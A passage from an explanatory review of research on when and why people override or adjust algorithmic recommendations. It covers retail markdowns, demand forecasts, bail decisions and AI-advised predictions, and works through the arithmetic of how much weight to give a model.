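The same calculation for the franchises gives an average override of about 32 percent (17.2 / 0.536). So the averages of 11.6 and 17.2 differ mainly because franchise managers overrode the software much more often than own-store managers. When managers did override it, both groups changed the price by about the same percentage.

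Both kinds of manager overrode more when stock was high, but they reacted differently to workload. When they had more prices to set, own-store managers overrode more and franchise managers slightly less, though the franchise result is only weakly significant. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers may have left the harder problems to the software. Own-store managers all set their prices at Zara's headquarters, and may have felt they had to prove themselves to one another. The data don't test either explanation.

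### Old habits and useful knowledge

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that the managers were still following their old rule. The software's median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, whereas the managers' median decision was to cut it by about 20 percent. When managers overrode the software, they also typically ended up with one category fewer than it recommended.

If a manager overrides a recommendation to merge two categories, the size of the override depends on the gap between their prices and need not reflect how much she distrusts the recommendation. Suppose the software recommends keeping one category of tops at €19.95, and the next category down is priced at €14.95. To merge them, she has to cut the first price by 25 percent. If the second category were priced at €17.95, a 10 percent cut would be enough.

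The pilot's result suggests that many of these overrides cost money, and managers' incentive pay gave them little reason to give up revenue on purpose. But the records don't show what each product would have earned at the recommended price. Some managers may have cut the price of a slow seller because they knew it had gone out of fashion. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that their data cannot prove that a particular bias caused the overrides.

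The study's main model also leaves out the recommended price and the recommended markdown. Its only predictors are the stock, the number of prices to set, and indicators for the week, product group and country. Dividing each deviation by the recommended price treats a €5 change to a €20 top the same as a €25 change to a €100 coat, but it doesn't test whether managers change expensive and cheap clothes by the same percentage.

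The omission also affects the result for stock. If the software recommended larger markdowns for overstocked products, some of the association between stock and deviation may really be an association with the size of the markdown.

Zara's rules by themselves created an association between larger recommended markdowns and larger upward deviations, because prices could not rise during the sale. If a top cost €20 last week and the software recommends €20 again, the manager can only go lower. If it recommends €10, she can also go back up to €20, a deviation of 100 percent. In general, a recommended markdown of m allows an upward deviation of up to m/(1 − m), which is 25 percent for a 20 percent markdown and 100 percent for a 50 percent markdown. Even managers who chose at random among the permitted prices would make larger upward deviations when the recommended markdown was large.

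Another reason for caution is that the correction depends on the assumed normal distribution, because Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used the same features to explain whether managers overrode and by how much. The model estimates the correlation between the unrecorded reasons for overriding and the unrecorded reasons for a large deviation. In own-store countries, the estimate was 1.000, the highest possible value. Managers may have made only one decision, in which stronger disagreement made an override both more likely and larger. But an estimate at the limit can also mean that the two decisions were hard to separate statistically. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca checked how much the correction varied between cases and judged the problem mild.

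### Two changes to the display

To get managers to follow the software more often, Zara added a revenue score to their screens in 2011. The score was clearance-sale revenue as a percentage of the initial stock's value at regular prices. Franchise managers did not follow the software detectably more often afterwards.

In 2012 Zara also began showing managers their own scores for the same product group and week of the previous year. A score of 40 is hard to interpret alone, but a manager who sees that she had 44 at this point last year knows she is behind. After the change, adherence in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store countries, from a baseline of 46.4 percent.

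The estimate is the change in franchise countries minus the change in own-store countries. If adherence had risen by 12 points in the franchises and by 2.5 points in own-store countries, the result would be 9.5 points. Own-store managers had asked for the new displays and may have responded to them too, in which case 9.5 is too low. But the franchises started further behind and might have caught up anyway. Zara made the change everywhere at once, so there was no randomly chosen control group.

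Adherence rose by 15.3 points in the quarter of franchise countries where it had been lowest and fell by 4.7 points in the quarter where it had been highest. Some managers in the lowest group had probably had an unusually low season, and some in the highest group an unusually high one, so both groups would have moved towards the average without a new display. The rise in the lowest group is therefore not good evidence that the display persuaded sceptical managers.

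The 9.5-point figure measures how often managers overrode the software, not the size of their overrides. Average adherence stayed below 70 percent even after both changes. Revenue scores were generally higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but the clothes, the economy and the managers' experience had also changed.

### Managers who raise prices and managers who cut them

At Zara, most overrides lowered the price. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) reports the opposite pattern in a field experiment at a pharmacy chain that let store managers change prices. The managers began to use this freedom after two months, mainly by raising the prices of expensive drugs, and the chain lost significant sales and revenue. The effect was strongest among less experienced managers and in stores with little competition.

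Participants in follow-up laboratory experiments also tended to raise prices. The increases were larger when participants had to click to see how demand depended on price than when that information was already on the screen. When they could choose from a list of products, they concentrated on the expensive ones.

This finding comes closer than the Zara study to linking overrides with the size of the number. But managers who concentrate on expensive drugs may be changing those prices more often, by a larger percentage, or both. They also have a good reason to focus on expensive drugs, since the same percentage change is worth more money on them. The hotel managers who left small price changes alone similarly saved their time for cases that mattered more. The study's abstract also doesn't establish that an algorithm set the starting prices, so the managers may have been departing from an ordinary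 price list.

An algorithm at the online fashion retailer Zalando sets a discount of between 0 and 70 percent for each product in each country, and the resulting price takes effect unless a manager overrides it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that overrides accounted for about 7 percent of daily prices, 15 percent of revenue and 7 percent of profit. Managers could only lower the algorithm's price, so these records contain no upward overrides.

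The managers also proposed one discount per product for all countries. A manager who wants 40 percent deviates by 20 points where the algorithm set 20 percent and by 5 points where it set 35 percent. Her deviations would vary with the algorithm's discount even if she ignored the algorithm.

Products with overrides earned less than half as much profit per euro of revenue as the rest, according to the shares above. But managers may have picked products that were already selling badly, so this comparison doesn't show that the overrides reduced profit. Huelden and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which they blocked overrides for some products and allowed them for others.

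The first experiment tested blocking managers' price overrides on 32,000 products in 12 countries. It included only overrides that a formula had predicted would do relatively badly, based on the expected profit margins at the algorithm's price and the manager's price. Blocking these overrides raised profits on average, and it helped most where the formula had predicted the worst results.

The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking every override reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. Overrides with high ratings from the formula increased profit. Blocking those with low ratings again seemed to raise profit, but this time the difference was not statistically significant, probably because there were fewer such cases.

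Helpful and harmful overrides may therefore have cancelled out, leaving no overall effect on profit. Huelden and colleagues sorted overrides by predicted effect, not by size. The two orderings probably overlap, since a very large extra discount will often have a poor predicted margin, but a manager who knows that a style has gone out of fashion may be right to make a large price cut.

### Large and small adjustments to forecasts

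Companies that forecast demand have longer records of this kind, and researchers can check whether each adjustment helped by comparing the forecasts with actual sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected 66,068 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. In each company, software produced a forecast for every product, and staff from departments such as marketing and production met to agree on the final figure. They considered information such as planned promotions and weather forecasts.

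The manufacturers, which forecast monthly, adjusted between 61 and 92 percent of their forecasts. The retailer, which forecast weekly, adjusted 14 percent in one product group and 8 percent in another. The table shows the size of the adjustments as a percentage of the software's forecast.

| | Upward, mean | Upward, median | Downward, mean | Downward, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 57.5% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 13.8% |
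| Retailer | 60.7% | 32.6% | 40.3% | 26.6% |

Percentages exaggerate how much larger upward adjustments are than downward ones. Raising a forecast from 20 units to 100 is an increase of 400 percent, while lowering it from 100 to 20 is a decrease of 80 percent, although both move it by 80 units. Downward adjustments cannot exceed 100 percent, because a sales forecast cannot be negative, but upward adjustments have no limit, so a few very large ones can raise the mean a great deal.

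A fairer comparison treats doubling a forecast and halving it as equal changes. The retailer's median upward adjustment multiplied the forecast by 1.33, while its median downward adjustment was slightly larger, dividing the forecast by 1.36. For the manufacturers, the figures were 1.20 and 1.16, so upward adjustments were still slightly larger.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve a forecast, and more often went in the wrong direction. They attribute this to optimism. Planners may well have other reasons to forecast too high, such as fear of running out of stock. Whatever the motive, a forecast that is too high leads to unnecessary stock, because the stock systems treat it as unbiased.

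Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite the 2009 study as evidence that departures can be worthwhile only when they are large. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, reviews case studies with similar findings. At a British healthcare company, large adjustments improved forecasts more often than small ones. At a British pharmaceutical company that Fildes and Goodwin described in 2021, large downward adjustments improved accuracy, but upward adjustments, especially small ones, reduced it on average.

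Adjusting a software forecast reduces its error if the change goes in the right direction and is less than twice the original error. If the software forecasts 100 and actual sales are 110, any increase of less than 20 helps. Small adjustments seldom overshoot by that much, so those that do harm have usually gone in the wrong direction.

Planners probably make many of their large adjustments because they know of an event, such as a promotion, that the software doesn't account for. Many small adjustments may have no such basis. Fildes and colleagues mention experiments in which forecasters adjusted forecasts without any extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random fluctuations. So the benefit of large adjustments comes from the knowledge behind them, and a planner would not get it by doubling the size of her small adjustments.

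### Orders and product ranges

Supermarket managers also change the orders that software recommends, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with quantity. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets with automated ordering. Managers consistently placed orders earlier than the software recommended.

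Suppose the software recommends ordering nothing on Tuesday and 24 cartons on Friday, and the manager orders the 24 cartons on Tuesday and nothing on Friday. The records show deviations of +24 on Tuesday and −24 on Friday. She seems to raise small recommendations and cut large ones, although she agrees with the software about the total quantity. The percentage deviation for Tuesday is undefined because the recommendation was zero.

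Van Donselaar and colleagues note that managers may depart from such recommendations because their incentives differ from the system's goal of minimising cost, or because they think the system performs poorly. In the first case, an override can be reasonable for the manager and still increase that cost.

Some overrides have no size because the recommendation is a yes-or-no choice. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied merchants at a car parts retailer who could override software recommendations about which products to drop from the range. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, report that these overrides reduced profit overall but increased it for products in their growth stage. Such products have little sales history for the software to use, so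 one would expect a merchant's knowledge to be most useful for them.

### An algorithm that recommended only 1 or 4

A more recent laboratory experiment shows how the reason for an override and the limits of the price scale can together determine its size. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), pairs of participants played rival firms that set whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices were equal, and none would pay more than 4. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round. If one charged 3 instead, it earned 180 and the other earned nothing.

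In one version of the game, 100 participants could choose to receive recommendations from an algorithm and were free to override them. The algorithm had learned in simulations to keep prices high. It recommended 4 in the first round and for as long as both firms charged 4. After any undercutting, it recommended 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4.

Participants who overrode a recommendation of 4 lowered it by an average of 2.21, while those who raised a recommendation of 1 did so by an average of 1.66. Depending on the stage of the session, participants followed a 4 in 50 to 79 percent of cases and raised a 1 in 32 to 43 percent.

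A participant might go below 4 to take the rival's customers. Against a rival who follows the algorithm, this earns 210 over two rounds (180, then 30 in the punishment round), compared with 240 for keeping the price at 4. But a participant who expects the rival to undercut has good reason to go lower, since charging 4 would then earn nothing. The same expectation could explain why the average cut was more than twice the single step needed to undercut a price of 4.

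A firm that charges more than 1 when its rival charges 1 sells nothing. Participants may have accepted this loss to invite the rival back to higher prices. But because the algorithm waited for both firms to charge 1, these overrides kept its recommendations low for longer. Normann and colleagues suspect that algorithm aversion also contributed, with participants losing trust when a recommendation looked unprofitable. The experiment didn't include a human adviser for comparison, so it can't show how much of the behaviour was specific to algorithms.

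The price scale also shaped the deviations. From 4, a participant can go down four steps, but the only step up is to a price at which nobody buys. From 1, the only step down is to a price that earns nothing, but a participant can go up three steps to the highest price customers will pay.

| | Recommendation of 1 | Recommendation of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average override | +1.66 | −2.21 |
| As a share of the recommendation | 166% | 55% |
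| As a share of the available steps | 55% of 3 | 55% of 4 |

In absolute terms, then, participants departed further from the larger recommendation. As a share of the recommendation, they departed three times as far from the smaller one. As a share of the available steps, there was no difference. (The exact match is partly luck, as it depends on treating 0 but not 5 as an available price.)

Participants could also infer from the size of the recommendation what had just happened, because a recommendation of 1 always followed a round in which the prices had not matched at 1 or 4. They may have been reacting to their rival's behaviour, and might have reacted the same way to a recommendation of 2.

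### Do people depart further from larger recommendations?

None of these studies shows whether, other things being equal, people depart further from a large recommendation than from a small one. In the Zara data, overrides were larger when stock was high and, in own-store countries, when there were more prices to set. The pharmacy managers concentrated on expensive products, though perhaps not in response to an algorithm. The forecasting studies show that an adjustment's accuracy depends on its direction and size, but they don't show whether larger forecasts get larger adjustments.

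An analyst with recommended and final prices could estimate how the size of the overrides changes with the recommendation R by fitting

log(absolute deviation) = a + k × log(R)

Suppose the average override is proportional to the recommended price raised to the power k. Managers change the prices of cheap and expensive products by the same amount of money if k is 0, and by the same percentage if k is 1. If the average override is €3 for products with a recommended price of €10 and €6 for products at €40, it doubles when the price quadruples, so k is 0.5. The override falls from 30 to 15 percent of the recommended price. Zero has no logarithm, so estimating k from logarithms leaves out the prices managers didn't change. The analyst would have to estimate separately whether managers override expensive products more often.

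A single value of k might still not show how managers decide. Chen and colleagues describe a petrol station manager who accepts the software's price unless it exceeds a cap. With a cap of $5.00, she leaves a recommendation of $4.80 alone, takes 10 cents off $5.10 and takes 50 cents off $5.50. Her deviations grow with the recommendation only above the cap, where each extra cent recommended adds a cent to the deviation. If she based the cap on the price at a competitor across the road, it would change whenever that price did.

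Zara's records contain the recommended and final prices needed for this calculation. But expensive and cheap clothes differ in more than price, so k alone wouldn't show whether a higher recommended price causes larger deviations.

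## Is staying close to the score a bias?

A doctor whose final estimate is close to a calculator's score may have anchored on it, or she may have given it the weight its accuracy deserved. She may also have been influenced by the possible penalties or rewards for departing from the score.

### The best weight

As with the forecasts in the city game, the best weight on a model depends on the error variances of the person (s²) and the model (t²). If the two errors are independent and neither tends to go in one direction, it is the person's error variance divided by the sum of both:

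w = s² / (s² + t²)

If the person's typical error is 12 points and the model's is 6, the best weight on the model's number is 144 / (144 + 36) = 0.8, so someone who ends up close to that number is using it well.

At any weight w, the expected squared error is (1 − w)²s² + w²t². The table gives its square root for three different models, each used by the same person, whose typical error is 12 when she works alone.

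| Model's typical error | Best weight | Her error at the best weight | Her error at a weight of 0.5 | Her error if she copies the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12 |
| 24 | 0.2 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 24 |

If she always moves halfway, she does worse with the accurate model than if she copied it, and worse with the inaccurate model than if she ignored it. Whether the average weight of about 0.5 in many experiments is too high or too low therefore depends on the relative accuracy of the person and the model.

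Independence is a doubtful assumption, because the person and the model often work from the same file. If their errors have a correlation of c, the best weight becomes

w = (s² − cst) / (s² + t² − 2cst)

If her typical error is 12, the model's is 6, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight on the model's number is exactly 1, so she should copy it. Her estimate is less useful when it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the model's. Her best reason for departing from the model's number is that she has information the model lacks.

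*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) cites research in which the weight people gave an algorithm's prediction depended only weakly on how informative it was compared with their own forecast. Someone with this habit will rely too much on weak models and too little on strong ones, so over-reliance and under-reliance can have the same cause.

In the paper's own experiment, on pension portfolios, most participants moved in the direction the AI recommended, but they kept considerable weight on their first choice and often made further changes that the AI had not recommended. The advice changed how much risk they took without detectably improving their returns for that risk. Holding back from the advice is hard to call an error, since the advice may not match how much risk a saver wants. Two general-purpose models given the same information also gave materially different advice, so savers who copied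 their AI would have ended up with different portfolios depending on which model they used.

### An AI with an inflated accuracy figure

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) treated agreement with an AI as a measure of anchoring bias. In the first experiment, 47 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, using ten facts such as past failures, absences and the parents' education. The workers practised on 15 students, seeing the right answer and the AI's prediction after each one. The researchers told them that the AI was 85 percent accurate. It was that accurate on the 15 practice students, whom the researchers had chosen to produce that figure, but it was right only 66.5 percent of the time on the full test data.

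The workers then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction in view, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. The researchers reversed a correct prediction for eight of these students, which lowered the accuracy of the predictions shown to 58.3 percent.

Workers rejected the reversed predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent of the time when they had 25. They rejected the other predictions about 10 percent of the time, whatever the time limit. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that people start from the AI's answer and move away from it if they have time. The trend only just differed from zero, with a 95 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second. Extra time might also simply help people read the file, whether or not they start from the AI's answer.

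The second experiment had 479 workers and a weaker AI, which lacked three of the facts the workers could see, including weekly study hours. The workers again heard that it was 85 percent accurate, but it was right about 60 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone were right 61.8 percent of the time, while those who saw its prediction were right 36 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the time limit and display. Shorter time limits could explain part of that gap, but one group with the AI had the same 25 seconds as the people working alone and was right only 37.5 percent of the time.

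Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, argues that these workers behaved reasonably. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85 percent accurate, and the practice cases confirmed it. To match the unaided group when the AI was wrong, the workers would have had to ignore it completely. They did better than the unaided group when the AI was right, and overall accuracy was between 61 and 62 percent with or without the AI. Collins suspects that if the AI really had been 85 percent accurate, the complaint would have been that people followed it too little.

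The formula that Rastogi and colleagues use to define anchoring makes his point precise. In terms of odds, it is

final odds = (odds from the file)^α × (odds from the advice)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A person who follows Bayes' rule has α, β and γ all equal to 1. Anchoring means a β above 1, as if the person counted the AI's advice more than once. Advice that is right 85 percent of the time should multiply the odds by 85/15, or about 5.7, and advice that is right 60 percent of the time should multiply them by 60/40, or 1.5. A worker who knew the AI was 60 percent accurate would need a β of about 4.3 to trust it as much as an unbiased worker who believed it was 85 percent accurate. Both workers would agree with the AI equally often, so we can't tell from the rate of agreement which of them is biased.

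The best reply to Collins is that workers also followed wrong advice when the case file gave them grounds to doubt it. In all eight reversed cases, the model had originally made the opposite prediction from the file. The workers evidently saw grounds for doubt too, since they rejected these reversed predictions far more often than the rest, but they still accepted between a third and a half of them.

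But grounds for doubt may not be grounds for rejection. In the reversed cases, the model had originally given the correct answer a probability of 60 to 80 percent, which means odds of between 1.5 and 4 to 1 against the prediction on the screen. A worker who believed in 85 percent accuracy would have put the odds in its favour at 5.7 to 1. If she treated the file and the advice as separate pieces of evidence, she should have accepted all eight reversed predictions. By this rough standard the workers departed from the AI too often. (The standard is rough because the model's probability only stands in for how the file looked to a worker, and because several odd predictions in a row would be a reason to trust the AI less.)

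Bias would be clearer if the score pulled people just as strongly when they had reason to think it was worthless. Rastogi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied even on algorithms that the researchers had described as inaccurate. Kovach and colleagues conclude from the age experiment that an overall accuracy figure may not be enough to make people update by Bayes' rule, at least when their beliefs about the AI's accuracy are already roughly right. The altered COMPAS scores are weaker evidence of bias, because the workers who followed them could not have known the scores were false.

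Two studies from 2019 and 2022 found that people followed recommendations more closely when they saw them at the start than when they had first given a provisional answer. The order doesn't change the model's accuracy, so someone who weighed the model's answer and their own by accuracy alone would reach the same final answer either way. Anchoring on the recommendation would produce this difference, although people can also anchor on their provisional answer.

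If anchoring alone keeps people close to the score, how far they depart from it depends on the score, their own estimate, and how hard they think. Anchoring alone doesn't explain why that distance would change with who sees the decision or who takes the blame for it.

### When an error against the recommendation costs more

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe people who stay close to a recommendation because they lose more from an error when they went against it than from the same error when they followed it. Their main example is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant on bail.

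Suppose jailing someone who would have behaved counts as a loss of 1, and releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear counts as a loss of 4. The judge should release the defendant if the risk is below 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. Now add a further loss of 5 if the release goes wrong after an algorithm recommended jail. When the algorithm recommends jail, she releases only if the risk is below 1 / (1 + 4 + 5), or 10 percent. If she has heard the defendant, taken the recommendation into account and put the risk at 15 percent, she would release him on the merits, but she jails him to protect herself. A doctor with the same losses who puts the risk of a disease at 15 percent would skip a test on the merits, but she orders it if the software recommends it.

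The further cost can come from institutions. A doctor facing a malpractice claim must show that she didn't depart from accepted practice, and a manager can explain a bad hire more easily if the algorithm favoured the candidate. It can also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If people compare their results with what the recommendation would have given them, and weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, the further cost equals the ordinary cost of the error. For the judge that is 4, which puts her limit at 1/9, or 11 percent.

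Penalties of this kind probably fall mostly on people who ignore a warning, because an unnecessary test rarely leads to a lawsuit and nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. People are therefore likely to be more reluctant to ignore a warning than to take precautions the algorithm didn't recommend. Even if this caution is sensible for a judge, it is a mistake from the public's point of view, because it keeps her from using what she learned in court. McLaughlin and Spiess show that people in this position can make worse decisions with a recommendation than with none.

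When the algorithm gives a risk score instead of a recommended action, the further loss may grow with the score. If that loss is 5 times the score, the judge's limit falls from 15.4 percent at a score of 30 percent to 10.5 percent at a score of 90 percent, so she needs stronger grounds to go against a higher score.

Fear of blame changes what people do at a given level of risk, but not necessarily their estimate of that risk. An experimenter could separate it from anchoring by asking for both an estimate and a decision. Anchoring should move the estimate, while fear of blame should change the decision even when the estimate stays at 15 percent. The GPs in the cancer-risk experiment changed their estimates a great deal and their decisions hardly at all, the reverse of the blame pattern. But they were judging hypothetical patients, and no one could sue them.

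McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat penalty for any departure, even a correct one. Applied to prices or forecasts, this would make people copy the model when they disagree with it slightly and use their own number when they disagree strongly. The records would then contain many exact matches and many large deviations but few small ones, whereas people who anchor and adjust should leave small deviations as well. This pattern is hard to interpret in the hotel managers' records, because the effort of setting a price by hand would produce it too. A flat penalty can even make people follow a recommendation they know to be wrong, which a penalty only for errors would not do, because someone who is certain of being right doesn't expect to incur it.

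Evidence from bail courts suggests that judges respond to more than the score. Kentucky judges already saw defendants' risk scores. In June 2011, they also began to receive explicit recommendations, but only for scores below a cutoff. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Judges had the same scores before and after, so anchoring on the score can't explain the change. Albright attributes it to the recommendation reducing judges' liability for mistakes. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what policymakers wanted.

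Adherence also changes with public scrutiny. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges seeking re-election are much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the election, and return to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changes. This pattern fits fear of blame better than anchoring, since there is no reason to expect anchoring to vary with elections. But judges might become stricter before an election even without an algorithm, because voters dislike leniency.

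### Which advisers can take the blame

Whether people stick to an algorithm's number to avoid blame depends on whether they think others will accept it as an excuse. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking* (published online in 2023), asked 143 managers from German-speaking countries to forecast a company's sales of walking aids. The managers saw a recommended forecast, from either a marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it. Those whose forecast missed by more than 10 percent had to write an explanation for the board, but some managers were exempt if they had left the recommendation unchanged.

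The recommendation was deliberately poor, because its formula was unsuited to growing sales. All managers saw the same number.

| Stated adviser | Average adjustment without cover | Average adjustment with cover | Average error without cover | Average error with cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% | 16.98% | 18.40% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% | 16.96% | 16.97% |

When managers could blame a human expert for a bad forecast, they stayed closer to it, and their average error was higher. When they could blame an AI, they adjusted the forecast slightly more, but the increase was small enough to be chance. Anchoring on the number can't explain this difference, because all four groups saw the same number.

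The rules protected managers equally whether they followed the AI or the expert. Aschauer and colleagues argue that managers doubted whether a superior would hold an AI responsible. Consistent with this, protected managers who felt more at ease dealing with the AI adjusted its forecast by 4.48 percent, compared with 6.85 percent for those who felt less at ease.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The effect of cover differed between the two advisers, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The researchers also excluded 82 of the original 225 managers for failing comprehension questions. Of those who remained, 87 had no cover and 56 had it, so the exclusions may have left different kinds of people in the groups.

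Managers were protected from blame only if they left the forecast unchanged, so blame avoidance should lead more of them to do that. Those who adjusted it at all lost that protection, so they had no reason to keep the adjustment small. An average adjustment of 2.76 percent could therefore come from a mix of unchanged forecasts and larger adjustments, while anchoring alone would make everyone's adjustments smaller.

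### Overriding the algorithm to look skilled

People can also depart from a good recommendation because they fear for their reputation. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who forecasts which of two outcomes will occur. The worker is either skilled or unskilled, with equal probability, and knows which. The algorithm is more accurate than an unskilled worker but less accurate than a skilled one. The manager sees both the algorithm's forecast and the worker's, then learns the outcome. The worker wants the manager to think he is skilled.

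The firm would do best if unskilled workers copied the algorithm and skilled workers used their own judgment. But then a single override would prove that a worker was skilled, so every unskilled worker would want to override the algorithm too, and the arrangement would not last. If unskilled workers instead overrode the algorithm every time they disagreed with it, an override would be weak evidence of skill, and their overrides would usually turn out to be wrong. They would then do better to copy the algorithm some of the time.

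In equilibrium, unskilled workers sometimes override the algorithm when they disagree with it, just often enough that the credit for independence balances the greater risk of being wrong. Nobody in this model misjudges the algorithm, but the firm still gets worse forecasts than it could have.

Weitzner gives an example in which the unskilled worker is right 55 percent of the time, the algorithm 60 percent and the skilled worker 62 percent. The unskilled worker follows the algorithm in only 1.5 percent of disagreements, and the firm's forecasts are right 58.5 percent of the time, less often than the algorithm alone. If the three accuracies are instead 55, 70 and 80 percent, then under the same equations the unskilled worker follows the algorithm in about 20 percent of disagreements. The firm's forecasts are then right about 69 percent of the time, which is still slightly below the algorithm's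 accuracy. Efficient use of the algorithm would have raised that to 75 percent.

The model also predicts more overrides when the algorithm is less accurate, even if it is still better than the unskilled worker. Overriding a less accurate algorithm is less risky, and it makes a better impression because skilled workers disagree with such an algorithm more often.

Overrides that do worse than the algorithm fit this account but don't prove it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But judges who honestly overestimated their own judgment would produce the same result.

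A better test is to change what the manager can see. Almog (2025) did this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* with 450 remote workers in the United States, who sorted images with the help of AI recommendations. Their chance of a contract extension depended on feedback from an evaluator. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, the workers adopted its recommendations less often and performed worse. Anchoring doesn't predict this, because the workers could see the recommendations equally well in both cases.

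The workers feared that heavy reliance would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. The effect persisted even when the evaluator had been reassured about the workers' strong record on the platform. Under Weitzner's model, the effect should be weaker there, since an evaluator who already thinks highly of a worker has less to learn from an override. The workers may have wanted to look independent as well as accurate.

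When there are only two possible outcomes, a worker can only follow the model or override it. With prices or sales forecasts, he can also choose how far to depart from the model's number. If he wants to look skilled, we should expect him to avoid copying the number exactly and to depart from it further than his own information justifies. Hiding the recommendation from his manager should then bring him closer to it. If he followed the model only to avoid blame, hiding it should move him further away, because he would lose his excuse.

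## Can algorithm aversion cancel the gain from a more accurate model?

Algorithm aversion can cancel the gain if people give the better model much less weight than they gave the old one. In experiments, people turn away from algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, but there is little evidence that people give a model less weight because it has improved. More often, they keep giving the model too little weight and get only part of the benefit.

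### How far the weight has to fall

If the person's errors and the model's are independent, the mean squared error of the final judgement is (1 − w)²s² + w²t², where w is the weight given to the model, s is the person's typical error and t is the model's. Suppose a planner's own forecasts have a typical error of 20 and her company's model has one of 15. If she gives the model a weight of 0.6, her mean squared error is 0.16 × 400 + 0.36 × 225 = 145. The company then buys a model with a typical error of 10. At the same weight, her mean squared error drops to 100. If she distrusts the new model and gives it a weight of only 0.4, her mean squared error is 160, which is worse than the 145 she had with the old model.

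| Weight on the new model | Mean squared error | Compared with the old model at 0.6 (145) | Compared with copying the new model (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 260 | worse | worse |
| 0.4 | 160 | worse | worse |
| 0.44 | 145 | no gain | worse |
| 0.5 | 125 | better | worse |
| 0.6 | 100 | better | equal |
| 0.8 | 80 | better | better |

The best weight is 0.8, and the gain from the upgrade disappears below about 0.44. At a weight of 0.5, the planner gets part of that gain but still does worse than the new model alone. Every row is far better than the 400 she would get working alone, so even the first row would count as a success in a study comparing people who have a model with people who don't. The first four rows would count as failures if the comparison were with the model alone.

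She can also lose much of the improvement without trusting the model any less. The upgrade lowers the model's error variance by 125 (from 225 to 100), but it lowers the error variance of her final forecast by only w² times that amount. At a weight of 0.6, she gets 36 percent of the reduction, or 45 points. At the weights of 0.35 to 0.65 found in most experiments, she gets between 12 and 42 percent.

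When the two sets of errors have correlation c, the formula gains a third term, 2w(1 − w)cst. With a correlation of 0.5 for both models, the planner's mean squared error is 217 with the old model at a weight of 0.6, 148 with the new one at 0.6, and 208 with the new one at 0.4. She now does better than she did with the old model as long as her weight on the new one is above about 0.38. But the best weight on the new model is 1, so any lower weight gives her a larger error than copying it would.

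The correlation between her errors and the model's may also differ between the two models. Suppose the old model's errors were independent of hers, while the new model's have a correlation of 0.5 with hers because it relies on the same signals as she does. If she keeps her weight on the model at 0.6, her mean squared error rises from 145 to 148, even though the new model is more accurate and she trusts it as much as the old one.

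Yes-or-no decisions work in a similar way. Almog models a worker who adopts the AI's answer whenever his own chance of being right is below some cut-off. The worker's accuracy rises with the cut-off until the cut-off equals the AI's accuracy, then falls. Suppose his chance of being right is spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent across cases, and he always knows what it is. With an AI that is right 70 percent of the time and a cut-off of 70 percent, he is right in 79 percent of cases. A new AI that is right 80 percent of the time brings him to 83 percent if he keeps the old cut-off, and to 84 percent if he raises it to 80. To lose the whole gain, he would have to lower the cut-off to about 58, keeping his own answer even when it is little better than a guess.

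### Turning away from a model after seeing it err

The best-known evidence that people lose trust in a superior model comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reported five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants read eight facts about a business school applicant and forecast how well that person had done compared with classmates. In the other two, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. A simple statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same facts.

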